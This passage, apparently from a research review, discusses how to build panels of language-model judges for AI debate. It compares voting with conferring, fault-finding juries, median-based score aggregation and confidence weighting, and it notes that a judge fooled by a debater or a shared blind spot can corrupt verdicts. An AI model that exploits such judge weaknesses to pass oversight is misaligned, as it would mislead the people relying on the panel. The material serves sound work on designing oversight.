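Seven varied judges gained 6.0 points by conferring, while seven identical ones lost 2.9. The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that variety was the cause. The varied panels included GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which differ from Claude Sonnet 4 in ability and in how firmly they keep an assigned belief. Among judges that worked alone and started from the false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude's from 13.1% to 8.1%. Seven copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro might therefore have gained from conferring too, but nobody tested them. The varied judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

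Part of the gain from discussion only made up for the accuracy lost during the debate. The seven varied judges were right 61.3% of the time before the debate and 58.3% after it, so the debate and discussion together raised their accuracy by three percentage points.

Carro and colleagues did not test voting in varied panels, the comparison a designer most needs. Seven independent judges, each right 58.3% of the time, would reach about 68% accuracy by majority vote, more than the 64.3% that the average judge reached after conferring. These judges were not independent, so a real vote would probably have done worse than 68%. But conferring raised accuracy by 8.5 points in panels where most judges started with the true belief, and by only 3.5 points in the others. Much of the gain may therefore have come from wrong minorities joining right majorities, in which case a vote would have produced the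 same verdict without discussion.

### Why more judges did not help

Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference under any procedure, but the design made a difference unlikely. A larger panel normally does better because its majority is more likely to be right. Carro and colleagues removed that advantage by fixing the split of beliefs at two to one or four to three and giving the majority the false belief in half the panels of each size. Their result shows that extra judges don't overcome a majority's error, but they may still help when a panel is chosen at random.

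Other experiments suggest that adding judges to a panel helps little because their errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that a nine-judge panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 points lower than independent judges would have achieved. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their reliability statistically, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the right answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar was 46.3% with one judge, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Guessing between two responses would average 50%, so this result is a poor test of whether extra votes help a competent judge. The same study found that judges from different model families still made correlated errors when they shared a prompt.

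Panels help less when the individual judges are strong. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models that judged whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, and the best single judge, Phi-4, scored 89.55%. Every debate among the judges scored lower than its strongest member had scored alone, and the gap was 3.3 points for the best debate between different models. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of health advice, found that GPT-5 graded more harshly than people and Gemini 2.5 Pro more leniently. The best panels were only slightly better than single judges, even though such opposite biases should partly cancel out in a panel.

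### Finding faults instead of choosing sides

Identical judges can gain a great deal from one another when their task is to find errors. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models look for faulty steps in long solutions to competition mathematics problems. Each juror first listed the faulty steps it found, with the evidence for each. Then either the jurors debated their lists under a moderator, or a single model merged the lists. The score combined the share of faulty steps the jury flagged with the share of sound steps it did not flag.

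Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 after deliberating, 13 points more than the best of the three alone. Three copies of Qwen3.6-27B improved from 60.7 to 72.5. Most of the gain came from pooling the separate lists, so these results contradict those for identical panels in Carro and colleagues' experiment less than they seem to. Merging the lists without a discussion gave the gpt-oss jury 80.3 points at about half the cost. Across six juries, flagging every step that any juror had flagged did better than deliberation in two and worse in four.

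A majority vote scored 9 to 26 points below deliberation on this task because jurors seldom flagged exactly the same step. Suppose three jurors each find 60% of the faults, independently. Together they find 94% of the faults, but a majority vote keeps only the 65% that at least two of them find. Pooling their lists also adds false alarms. If each juror wrongly flags 5% of the sound steps, the combined list contains 14% of them. Someone then has to check the list, which is easier than finding the faults because each entry names a step and gives a reason.

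The jurors did not have to be varied to produce these gains, but the number of jurors still mattered for weaker models. A jury of five small and medium models scored 80.8, and its score fell to 76.8 with three jurors and 73.5 with two. The loss may be larger in practice, because Wang and colleagues used the known faults to remove the juror that contributed least each time, which a developer without an answer key couldn't do as well.

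### Recording verdicts before any discussion

Judges, like critics, can work separately first and confer afterwards. Each judge should read the debate alone, preferably with the sides in both orders if the judge is a model, and record a verdict, a confidence level and the claim that decided the verdict. If the judges confer later, the designer can see from these records who changed sides, and can still count the original votes.

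Votes should be weighted by confidence only if the judges' confidence has been shown to track their accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 61% of people's judgments after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Claude's confidence followed the belief that the researchers had assigned to it. Claude judges with the false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so weighting their votes by confidence could favour the wrong answer. Confidence recorded after a discussion is even less useful, because talking made people surer but no more accurate.

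*RoPoLL* proves that when judges give scores instead of verdicts, one corrupted judge can shift the average without limit. It proposes a more robust way of combining scores that tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. The median illustrates the idea. If four judges give a solution 2, 3, 3 and 4 out of 10 and a fifth, fooled by the debater, gives it 10, the average rises from 3 to 4.4 but the median stays at 3.

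When the judges' separate verdicts are unanimous, discussion can add little, because no judge holds the other answer. But unanimity doesn't prove the verdict is right. *When Consensus Acquits* explains that more agreement is always stronger evidence if the judges' information is independent given the truth, but not necessarily otherwise. For unanimous verdicts, an outside check is more useful than discussion. *JuryProbe* (2026) tries to identify cases where a panel may have accepted a false claim because its members share a blind spot, and sends those cases to be checked against evidence.

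Split verdicts are common, so how a panel handles them matters. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a panel of model judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions on 60 debates. When the judges are copies of one model choosing between two answers, voting without conferring is the safer default, because conferring brought such judges no gain and correct minorities often gave in to the majority. Conferring is more promising when the judges are different models and their recorded reasons point to a specific claim they can check. The judges should then discuss that claim without having to agree, and vote again separately.

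A designer should test this procedure on debates with known answers, including some in which the debaters have trained against the panel. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment defended fixed statements and could not learn what the judges got wrong, so the experiment did not test the protection that juries are supposed to provide against debaters who can.
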